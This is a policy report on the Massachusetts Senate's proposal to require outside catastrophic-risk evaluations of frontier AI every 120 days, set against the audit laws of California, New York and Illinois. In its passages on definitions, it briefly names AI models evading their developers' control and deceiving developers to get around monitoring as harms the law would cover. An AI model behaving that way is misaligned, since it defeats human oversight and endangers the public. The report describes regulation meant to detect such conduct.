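# The Massachusetts proposal for independent risk evaluations of frontier AI every 120 days, and the split between OpenAI and Anthropic

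## What Massachusetts is considering, and the terms needed to follow it

The Massachusetts proposal on frontier AI is a group of clauses in a state economic development bill. The central clause would require the largest developers of AI models to bring in outside evaluators at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would assess how much the models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack, and publish their findings. Massachusetts would be the first US state to require this, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). The state Senate passed the clause in July 2026. The House of Representatives had passed its own version of the bill about two weeks earlier, by 148 votes to 2, without any provisions on frontier AI, as Mendelsohn notes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*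 (2026). Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a single text by early December.

Massachusetts currently has no such rule, though headlines from August 2026, such as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026), could easily suggest otherwise. The Senate has voted for a clause, but no company has to do anything under it unless the House agrees and the bill gets past the governor.

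The clause is part of a broad economic development bill that authorizes $575.4 million in spending. The Massachusetts Senate's press release *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) lists other provisions, including two-family zoning across the state, safety rules for fast electric bikes, a ban on cryptocurrency kiosks and the return of happy hour in towns that want it. Very little of the bill concerns AI safety, which matters for how legislators will vote.

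Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat from Andover and Senate chair of the legislature's economic development committee, sponsored the AI provisions. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports his view that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards. Governor Maura Healey, also a Democrat, filed the original economic development bill without these safeguards. She has since called for federal regulation (NewBostonPost, *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’*, 2026). The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, would enforce the provisions by suing developers that break them.

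Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports the proposal and calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opposes the evaluation clause and wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois, which requires a yearly audit. The provisions would also cover Google, which makes the Gemini models.

### Which models and which companies

The frontier AI provisions (the "Senate text") would become chapter 93M of the state's General Laws. *Senate No. 3228* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), the official print of what the chamber passed, defines their terms.

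A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad body of data, produces general kinds of output and adapts to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips running continuously would need about 116 days.

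The count includes the operations used for the first training run and for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) and any other material change the developer makes to an earlier model. For example, a base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make the result a frontier model.

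A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual gross revenue above $500 million. Affiliates are entities under common control, so a large corporation's revenue counts toward the total for a small laboratory inside it. Only large frontier developers would have to undergo outside evaluation. A young company that trained a very large model with investors' money but has little revenue would have lighter duties: making some basic disclosures when it releases a model and reporting serious incidents. A bank or hospital that only uses someone else's frontier model is not a developer.

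The Senate text does not name the companies it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly meet both thresholds, since each trains frontier models and takes in far more than $500 million a year. Other companies are harder to judge from outside, mostly because of the computing threshold. Large companies publish their revenue but often don't disclose how much computing they used for a particular model.

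Computing power is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what legislators care about. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts and so know in advance whether the law will apply. But a threshold becomes outdated, and better methods may produce a dangerous model with less computing. The Senate text would therefore have the attorney general review the definitions every year and send the legislature recommended changes. These could include a new threshold, but only the legislature could enact it. In each review, the attorney general must consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it.

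### What counts as a catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" has a much narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the incident must be one in which the model does one of these things:

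- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

Much of what people fear from AI falls outside this definition. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would not count, even though they total $2 billion, because they are not a single incident. Lost jobs, biased decisions and a chatbot's harm to one vulnerable user do not count either. Nor does a fall in share prices, because the Senate text excludes lost equity value from property damage. The definition covers cyberattacks only when a model acts with no meaningful human supervision. On that wording, an attack in which a criminal closely directs the model at every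 step would not count, however costly it was.

There are also three express exclusions. The first covers information that anyone can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could point to a published textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model itself did not materially contribute to the harm.

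The Senate text separately defines a critical safety incident, which is an event that has already happened and that the developer must report, unlike a catastrophic risk, which is something that might happen. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, counts even if no one is hurt. So does a loss of control that injures a single person. A model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring also counts, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially risen.

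### Compliance audits and independent evaluations

The difference between checking a company's conduct and checking its models is central to the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Massachusetts Senate's amendment to the bill, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require both.

A yearly compliance audit would mainly check whether the company followed its frontier AI framework, a document the company writes to set out its protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law would prescribe the framework's topics but leave most of the substance to the company, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's abilities as dangerous. Once the company had published a framework, it would have to follow it. The auditor would also check whether the company made most of the other disclosures the law requires.

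At least every 120 days, an independent evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk that the company's models pose, considering what the models can do, how someone might misuse them and what safeguards are in place. The evaluator would not be limited by the company's framework. The evaluator would also review the company's latest risk report, which is its own published assessment of the danger, and state whether they disagree with it.

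An invented company, Larkfield AI, shows how the results can differ. In its framework, Larkfield promises to give every new model a written virology exam before release, and says it may release any model that scores under 70 percent with ordinary safeguards. Its newest model scores 61. Larkfield files the result, publishes the summary that the law requires and releases the model. The auditor compares the framework with the test logs and the release decision, finds that they match, and reports that Larkfield complied.

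The evaluator then gets access to the model and tests something the exam never covered. People with no laboratory training attempt a difficult procedure with the model's help, showing it photographs of each failed attempt. The model identifies their mistakes and explains how to correct them, as an experienced virologist might. The evaluator concludes that the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon and that Larkfield's safeguards would do little to prevent this. The auditor's report is still correct that Larkfield kept its promise, but the promise relied on a poor test.

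A company might also skip a test it had promised to run on a fairly harmless model, and so do badly in the audit even though the evaluator finds nothing to worry about. It would be a mistake to treat an evaluation as a stricter audit, because a company can make its audits easier by promising less, which would not help it with an evaluator.

Saying that Larkfield "fails" its evaluation is a slight simplification, because the Senate text sets no pass mark. The public would see the findings, but the state could not use them to halt AI development, as Ryan's report points out. However, a company that broke its own framework could be fined.

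Donnie Fowler, who heads OpenAI's US state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like an annual inspection of a car's brake lights and windshield wipers, while the Massachusetts evaluation is like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison conveys the difference in depth and burden fairly well. It works less well for standards, because an inspection station tests every car against a list written by the state, while much of the list in a compliance audit comes from the company under inspection.

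### How a Massachusetts bill becomes law

The Massachusetts legislature, formally called the General Court, has two chambers, and both must pass the same text before a bill can go to the governor. If the second chamber changes a bill, it goes back to the first for agreement. If that chamber refuses, a conference committee of three members from each chamber works out a compromise, according to the Massachusetts Senate Clerk's *How an Idea Becomes a Law*.

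The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026) opens with a committee's recommendation to strike out everything after the House bill's enacting clause, the formal line at the start of the bill, and replace it with the Senate's own text. The Senate therefore technically passed a single 337-page amendment to a House bill. The House rejected it, and the whole package went to conference, with the AI provisions as one of many points of difference.

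The Speaker of the House and the Senate President choose the conferees, two from the majority party and one from the minority in each chamber, according to *The Legislative Process in Massachusetts* (2002), a guide from PERAC, the state's pension oversight commission. House Clerk James writes in *Legislative Procedure Primer* that at least two conferees from each chamber must sign the report for it to be valid. Even if all three senators agree, then, two of the three House conferees must accept whatever the report contains on AI.

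Each chamber must accept or reject the conference report as a whole, without amending it. A rejected report returns to the conferees for more talks. A representative who likes the housing provisions but dislikes the evaluation clause cannot vote on them separately, so the conferees will most likely decide whether the clause is kept, narrowed or removed. If both chambers accept the report, each takes a final vote to enact the bill, the House before the Senate.

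Governor Healey would then have ten days to sign the bill, veto it, or send it back with a proposed amendment, which a governor may do only once per bill. If she did nothing, it would ordinarily become law on the eleventh day. A two-thirds vote in both chambers overrides a veto. A new law usually takes effect after 90 days, or at once if two-thirds of the legislature adopts an emergency preamble.

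The calendar can change these options. Formal sessions used to stop at the end of July in the second year of a term, but new rules let lawmakers hold them later for bills that come out of conference (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026). The outer limit is now the end of the two-year term on 5 January 2027. Bills that have not reached the governor's desk by then expire, and their sponsors must start again in the new legislature (Lisinski, *Lower your expectations*, 2026).

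The governor has more power over a bill that reaches her in the last days of the term. If the term ends before she signs or vetoes it, the bill dies, which is known as a pocket veto. An ordinary veto at that point would also be final, because the legislature that passed the bill could no longer override it.

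## From self-reporting to a yearly audit: state laws from 2024 to July 2026

Several state legislatures had considered outside checks on AI developers before the Massachusetts Senate voted for one. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York, Massachusetts and Illinois proposed making developers hire an outsider every year to check whether they were obeying the law. California's governor vetoed the first of these bills, and by October 2025 legislators had cut the outside check from the next three. Only Illinois has enacted a yearly audit, in July 2026, and it covers less than some of the earlier drafts would have.

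### California's audit: a veto, then a deletion

SB 1047, a bill by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. It would also have let the attorney general read the parts of a company's safety plan left out of the public version. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to the bill. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of AI experts to advise the state on what to do instead.

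The experts published their final report in June 2025 and recommended third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that they believed companies' commercial interests would not match the public's without openness and outside risk assessment.

Wiener wrote his second bill, SB 53, in response to the experts' advice. It initially included outside audits of companies' safety plans and practices, but legislators removed them in the last weeks before passage. The bill left an Assembly committee on 29 August 2025 in a weaker form, and by 5 September it had changed in dozens more places. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the paper asked who had made particular edits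 and why, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

The reason for dropping California's audit is unknown. Wiener had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group that later objected to the Illinois audit, and Anthropic had given technical assistance, but neither fact shows who wanted the clause removed.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers. Its main terms, including the computing and revenue thresholds, nearly match those in the Massachusetts Senate text.

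A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its own assessment of catastrophic risk and describes to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can report that. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

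California officials have few ways to check what companies submit. Companies may redact trade secrets from their published plans, and the state has no power to read the redacted passages. Theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The maximum fine is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft.

### New York's three versions of the RAISE Act

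State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the first version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and Alex Bores championed it in the Assembly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have made a large developer hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section." The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents and produced a signed report identifying any violations and assessing the company's internal controls. The company would have published a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have requested the full one.

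The audit had a wide scope because it covered compliance with "this section." The section barred a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required appropriate safeguards against that risk. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. An auditor could hardly have reported on compliance without forming some view of whether the safeguards were appropriate and the remaining risk reasonable. This would have made the bill's compliance audit fairly close to an independent evaluation.

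The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 without the audit requirement, which MultiState reports had raised concerns about effectiveness and cost to developers. The vote came within days of the California experts' recommendation in favor of audits. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also dropped the whistleblower protections. Bores's office considered most of them redundant under existing labor law. The bill kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases and still required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It replaced penalties based on the cost of training with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

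Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a third version. She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would later pass agreed changes, known in New York as chapter amendments. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." AI companies had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

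The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the June version and replaces it with California's system of frameworks and transparency reports. It removes the ban on risky releases, the state's right to see redacted passages, and the attorney general's power under the act to seek a court order against a violation. It limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

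New York went further than California in some respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law. That office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, although the act does not mention audits among them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

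New York's law does not require an audit, contrary to some news coverage. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, says the law requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for it to apply, but the enacted text contains no such clause. Cooley, comparing the three state laws, also finds that neither New York nor California requires an independent compliance audit.

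### What Finegold's own bill lost

Senator Finegold filed an AI safety bill in Massachusetts in January 2025, about ten weeks before the RAISE Act appeared. S.37, the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), closely followed SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as some costly fine-tuned versions.

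Under S.37, a "third-party investigator" would have examined every year whether the developer complied with a section that, like New York's first version, banned releases posing an unreasonable risk. The investigator would therefore have had to consider both how dangerous a model was and whether the paperwork was in order. The state's technology secretary would have written binding rules for these investigations and updated them at least once a year. An investigator who broke the rules could have owed $25,000 for a first offense and $50,000 for a later one.

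S.37 would also have required a senior officer of the company to send the attorney general a signed statement every year assessing the risk that the company's safety protocol might fail to prevent critical harm even if everyone followed it. An audit of whether a company keeps its own promises does not assess this risk, though under S.37 the company would have made the assessment itself.

The legislature's technology committee issued a redraft, S.2630, on 16 October 2025, less than three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. The redraft kept the old title, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), and a fund to support AI companies, but replaced nearly all the safety provisions. The new chapter had the same name as California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and much of the same wording. It also included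 a plan for a public computing cluster called MassCompute, the counterpart of California's CalCompute.

| | S.37 (January 2025) | S.2630 (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and of some fine-tuned models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Outside check | Yearly investigation of compliance | None |
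| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Redacted parts of the safety plan | Open to the attorney general on request | No right of access |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
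| Largest civil penalty for a developer's safety violations | 5 percent of the cost of training computation, then 15 percent | $1 million per violation |

For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, S.37 allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, while S.2630 allowed up to $1 million for each violation. But S.37's percentage-based penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or theft or created an imminent threat to public safety. Under S.2630, a company could owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a required report, even if nobody was hurt.

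S.2630 also had some advantages for the public. Under S.37, companies would have reported on newly released models mainly to the attorney general, while the redraft would have required a public report on every new frontier model. It would also have required summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models a company used internally. But no outsider would have checked the reports or summaries, so the state would have depended on the companies' own accounts.

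The committee published no explanation for the changes. California's wording probably appealed partly because the largest developers were already preparing to comply with it, so a matching Massachusetts law would have added little work. By mid-October 2025, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Finegold's bill had each lost its outside check.

### Illinois brings the audit back

Two Illinois bills laid the groundwork for the law that passed. Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat from Buffalo Grove, proposed third-party audits of large developers in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also dealt with chatbots. In February 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Libertyville, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which included frameworks and incident reports similar to California's. The Senate then replaced the entire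 text of SB 315, an unrelated bill from 2025, with a new AI safety act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

The Senate passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5, as *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reports. The House passed it 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

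OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law requiring a yearly outside audit. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel." Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Lawmakers estimate, according to Dougherty, that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, so their rules could influence how companies operate across the country. By supporting the law, OpenAI had accepted a yearly outside audit before its dispute with Anthropic over the Massachusetts proposal.

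TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected to the audit. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee in May that the state would be making private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certifications. The lack of standards is a problem. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but auditing frontier AI companies is new, and no state official has the job of writing detailed rules for it. S.37 would have given that job to the technology secretary. The objection about subjectivity is weaker, because the law mostly has the auditor compare a company's conduct with commitments the company wrote itself.

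#### What the Illinois law requires

The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use. These duties closely resemble California's.

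Illinois's audit clause describes the audit in nearly the same words as the clause New York had dropped. Both give a newly covered company 90 days to begin, and both require a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given enough authority to carry out the company's duties. Illinois adds rules on who may do the work. An auditing firm must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the firm, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

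The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and may recommend improvements. The report must also explain the audit's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest.

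Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. New York's first version would have let the attorney general see the full report on request, but the Illinois act does not. The Illinois drafters may have expected officials to obtain full reports in some other way, since the act exempts any full reports the state obtains from public records requests.

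Separately from the audit, a frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As in California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

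Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer can incur them by failing to get an audit or report an incident, making a false statement about risk, or breaking its own framework. The smallest company subject to these penalties would have annual revenue of $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. A published audit that describes violations might concern such a company more than the fine. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in later lawsuits.

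Accounts of the Illinois law differ on when it starts because it has two start dates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives both. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when incident reporting begins, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. No company will therefore have had an audit under the law by the time Massachusetts legislators must decide on their own bill.

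The act also provides for a future federal law. A company could comply with Illinois by following federal rules that the state agency had designated as equivalent, but the agency may designate only rules that include independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. A federal law limited to disclosure and incident reports would not qualify. (Congress could still override the Illinois law through preemption, whatever the agency thought of the federal rules.)

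### What an Illinois auditor does not judge

Illinois reused much of New York's audit wording, but its audit has a narrower scope. In both texts, the auditor checks compliance with one section of the law. In New York's first version, that section required appropriate safeguards and banned unreasonably risky releases. The Illinois section requires the company to write and follow a framework, publish certain documents and avoid materially false statements about risk. It contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, so the auditor does not have to decide whether a release was too dangerous.

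Larkfield AI, the hypothetical company whose virology exam missed a real danger, could therefore pass an Illinois audit. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, and have an evaluator confirm this, while its model remained "a risky thing to have out in the world." Wisor called the law a huge step forward and said the next step is more outside evaluation of the models' risks, including judgments on when they are ready for release.

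Cooley describes the auditor's task more broadly, saying that AI audits require companies to substantiate their judgments about model safety and show that their safeguards work. The statute supports this only in part, because what the auditor must check depends on what the company's framework promises. If the framework promises that safeguards will block a certain share of dangerous requests, the auditor would have to check whether they do, but there is much less to check if the company promises only to apply safeguards it considers suitable.

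The ban on false statements may somewhat widen the scope of an audit. If a company publicly calls a model's catastrophic risk low, that claim must not be materially misleading, and an auditor checking it might need to examine the evidence behind it. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly and reasonably relied on a weak test could be wrong about the danger and still receive a clean report.

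The auditor also need not check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours or punished an employee who raised a concern, because the reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections are in sections of the act that the audit doesn't cover. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the company followed that description. The attorney general enforces the reporting deadlines.

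## How the evaluation clause entered the economic development bill, June to July 2026

A Massachusetts House committee released an economic development bill on 6 July 2026, the day Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois audit requirement into law. The bill had no rules for frontier AI developers. On 24 July, the state Senate passed a version that would require both a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. Senators added the evaluation requirement on the last evening of debate, about two weeks after a House member had proposed something very similar.

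The bill's number changed each time a committee or chamber rewrote it, which makes the drafts easy to confuse.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Rules for frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 June | Governor Healey's bill, H.5386 | None |
| 22 June | Joint committee draft, H.5527 | A yearly audit, according to trade groups |
| 6 July | House Ways and Means draft, H.5562 | None |
| By 7 July | House amendment 166 (absent from the bill that passed) | Disclosure, a yearly audit and an evaluation at least every 180 days |
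| 8 July | Bill passed by the House, H.5576 | None |
| 16 July | Senate Ways and Means text, S.3178 | Disclosure, with no audit or evaluation |
| 23 July | Senate amendment 471, S.3224 | Adds a risk report, a yearly audit and an evaluation at least every 120 days |
| 24 July | Bill passed by the Senate, S.3228 | Everything in S.3178 and amendment 471, except a special commission that the amendment removed |

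### The House leaves AI safety out

Healey's bill, known as the Mass Wins Act, went first to the Joint Committee on Economic Development and Emerging Technologies. The committee reported its own draft on 22 June. PRIA, a bill-tracking service, lists the committee vote as 12 to 0. The draft offered $75 million in grants for using AI in fields such as health care, manufacturing and robotics.

Trade groups say this draft also required a yearly audit of frontier developers. They cite it as H 5227, but *An Act relative to Massachusetts winning global investment, talent, and innovation* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2026) shows that the correct number is H.5527. If they are right about the audit, the House Committee on Ways and Means removed it within two weeks, when it wrote the next version.

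The House version totaled $425.1 million and added many housing and transportation policies, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *House readies $425M economic bill, minus Healey's centerpiece proposal* (2026). Representative Mark Cusack of Braintree then offered amendment 166, co-sponsored by Representative Francisco Paulino. The amendment, which the Massachusetts Legislature posted as *AI Transparency*, would have created a full chapter on frontier AI, with published frameworks, incident reports, a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation at least every 180 days.

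Under Cusack's amendment, a company would have counted as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue from AI in the previous year, or had spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The later Senate text counts all revenue and has no test for research spending.

The two tests would cover different companies. Suppose a start-up has trained a frontier model, spent $2 billion on AI research last year and taken in $40 million. Cusack's amendment would have required it to undergo evaluations, but the Senate text would not. Only the Senate text would cover a retailer with $50 billion in sales that trains a frontier model, spends $600 million on AI research and earns $100 million from AI. Cusack's test therefore more closely fits the companies most involved in AI, but outsiders would find it harder to check because companies do not always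 report AI revenue or AI research spending separately.

Two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association, opposed the amendment in a letter dated 7 July (CCIA and SIIA, 2026). They wanted the state to study whether competent auditors existed before requiring audits. They wrote that audits would begin on 1 January 2027, but the date in the posted amendment is 1 July 2027. They also did not mention the 180-day evaluations, which would have been much more burdensome than the audit. They may have been reading an earlier draft.

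The House passed the bill without Cusack's chapter on 8 July, by 148 votes to 2. Members had first adopted five consolidated amendments, each combining proposals from many representatives. (The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the House Mass Wins Act* (2026) dates the vote to 9 July, but the official history gives 8 July.)

The House probably held no recorded vote on the chapter. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026) lists the roll calls on the five bundles as numbers 226 to 230, and the vote on passage was number 231. Cusack may have withdrawn the amendment, or House leaders may have left it out of the bundles. Either way, the 148 votes for the bill are weak evidence of whether representatives would accept independent evaluations.

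Some news reports in mid-July gave the wrong interval between evaluations and the wrong test for which companies are covered. They described evaluations every six months and a threshold based on research spending, terms that match Cusack's amendment. By then the House had already passed its bill without those terms, and the Senate never adopted them.

### The Senate committee writes disclosure rules

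The Senate Committee on Ways and Means released its text on 16 July. Sixteen members voted in favor, none voted against, and two reserved their votes, taking no position. Section 106 contained the new chapter 93M, which required large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and protected employees who raise concerns. The chapter was close to the California model, which Finegold's own bill had followed since it was redrafted in October 2025. Like Finegold's redrafted bill, it had no outside check.

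Section 153 would have set up a special commission. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026), Senator Mark Montigny of New Bedford offered an amendment to withhold money from the $75 million AI grant program until the commission had reported its findings to the legislature and the attorney general had issued safety regulations under chapter 93M. The Senate rejected the amendment.

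The commission, then, almost certainly concerned AI, and it may have been meant to study outside verification. Amendment 471 abolished it and also required the attorney general to set standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and report to two legislative committees on whether licensed evaluators could also check for harms smaller than a catastrophe. These are natural subjects for a study commission. If the commission was meant to study outside checks, the Senate moved within a week from studying them to requiring them. The trade associations had asked the House only for a study.

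### Amendment 471

Senator Michael Rush offered amendment 471, "Frontier AI Risk Reports and Independent Verification," with six other Democrats: Michael Moore, Jason Lewis, Paul Mark, Mark Montigny, Nick Collins and Lydia Edwards. Rush had voted for the weaker committee text a week earlier. Finegold, who sponsored the bill's AI provisions, was not one of the seven. His absence is weak evidence that he was reluctant to support the amendment, since the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a press release in which he praised the bill's AI guardrails, listed it among the Senate's main additions.

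Much of the amendment's wording matches or nearly matches Cusack's, including the instructions for reviewing a developer's risk report and the plan for building up a supply of evaluators. Either Rush's office worked from the House amendment or both men started from the same draft. The Massachusetts Senate's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026) did not change the committee's definition of a large frontier developer, so it did not restore Cusack's research-spending test.

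Rush's amendment shortened the maximum gap between evaluations from the 180 days in Cusack's amendment to 120. Cusack had set the same 180-day limit for the developer's own risk report, so one evaluation could follow each report. Rush kept 180 days for the report, so the two schedules no longer match. Cusack's amendment would also have barred anyone who took part in an evaluation from working for that developer as an employee, consultant or board member for a year after the report came out. Rush's amendment has no such ban, but it requires evaluators to be independent of the developer and to disclose conflicts of interest.

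The Senate adopted the amendment on the evening of Thursday 23 July, probably not long before an 8:28 p.m. roll call on taxes, since the journal lists only one other amendment between them. There was no roll call on the AI amendment, and the journal records only that senators adopted it "after remarks," not who spoke or what they said.

Senators considered Amendment 471 separately. They had adopted more than 130 other amendments in one vote and rejected about 120 in another, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Text of the Senate amendment to the House Bill* (2026).

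The reported debate was mostly about money. Minority Leader Bruce Tarr, a Republican, argued that the state could not borrow its way to growth and estimated that repaying $321 million in borrowing would cost about $500 million, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. Michael Rodrigues, the Democrat who chairs the Ways and Means Committee, replied that public investment had brought results before. The longest dispute was over a law that returns excess tax revenue to residents. Senators voted 31 to 8 to change its formula.

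That was one of only five recorded votes on some 600 amendments, according to the advocacy group Progressive Mass in *MA Senate Passes Its Economic Development Bill. What Happened During the Debate?* The other four concerned taxes and two-family housing. The journal also shows no roll call on passing the bill as a whole. It is therefore impossible to tell how many senators actively support the evaluation clause and how many just let it through.

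Late on Thursday 23 July, Finegold asked the Senate to suspend its rule against meeting past midnight. The Senate passed the bill in the first minutes of Friday 24 July and adjourned at 12:17 a.m. Its press release is dated 23 July, so some accounts give that as the date of the vote.

### Why AI rules are in a borrowing bill

The economic development bill was a plausible place for AI rules because Finegold's committee is responsible for both economic development and emerging technologies, and the bill already contained the AI grants. Senators also attached other technology rules, including a requirement that businesses tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot and a ban on armed robots. Finegold presented the grants and the safety rules as parts of one policy, saying the state could protect its residents and still compete.

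Massachusetts legislators also routinely use these bills to pass policy that has little to do with borrowing. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation counted 260 policy sections in the House version, 143 more than in Healey's. A proposal that might wait months for its own vote can pass as part of a package that most members support.

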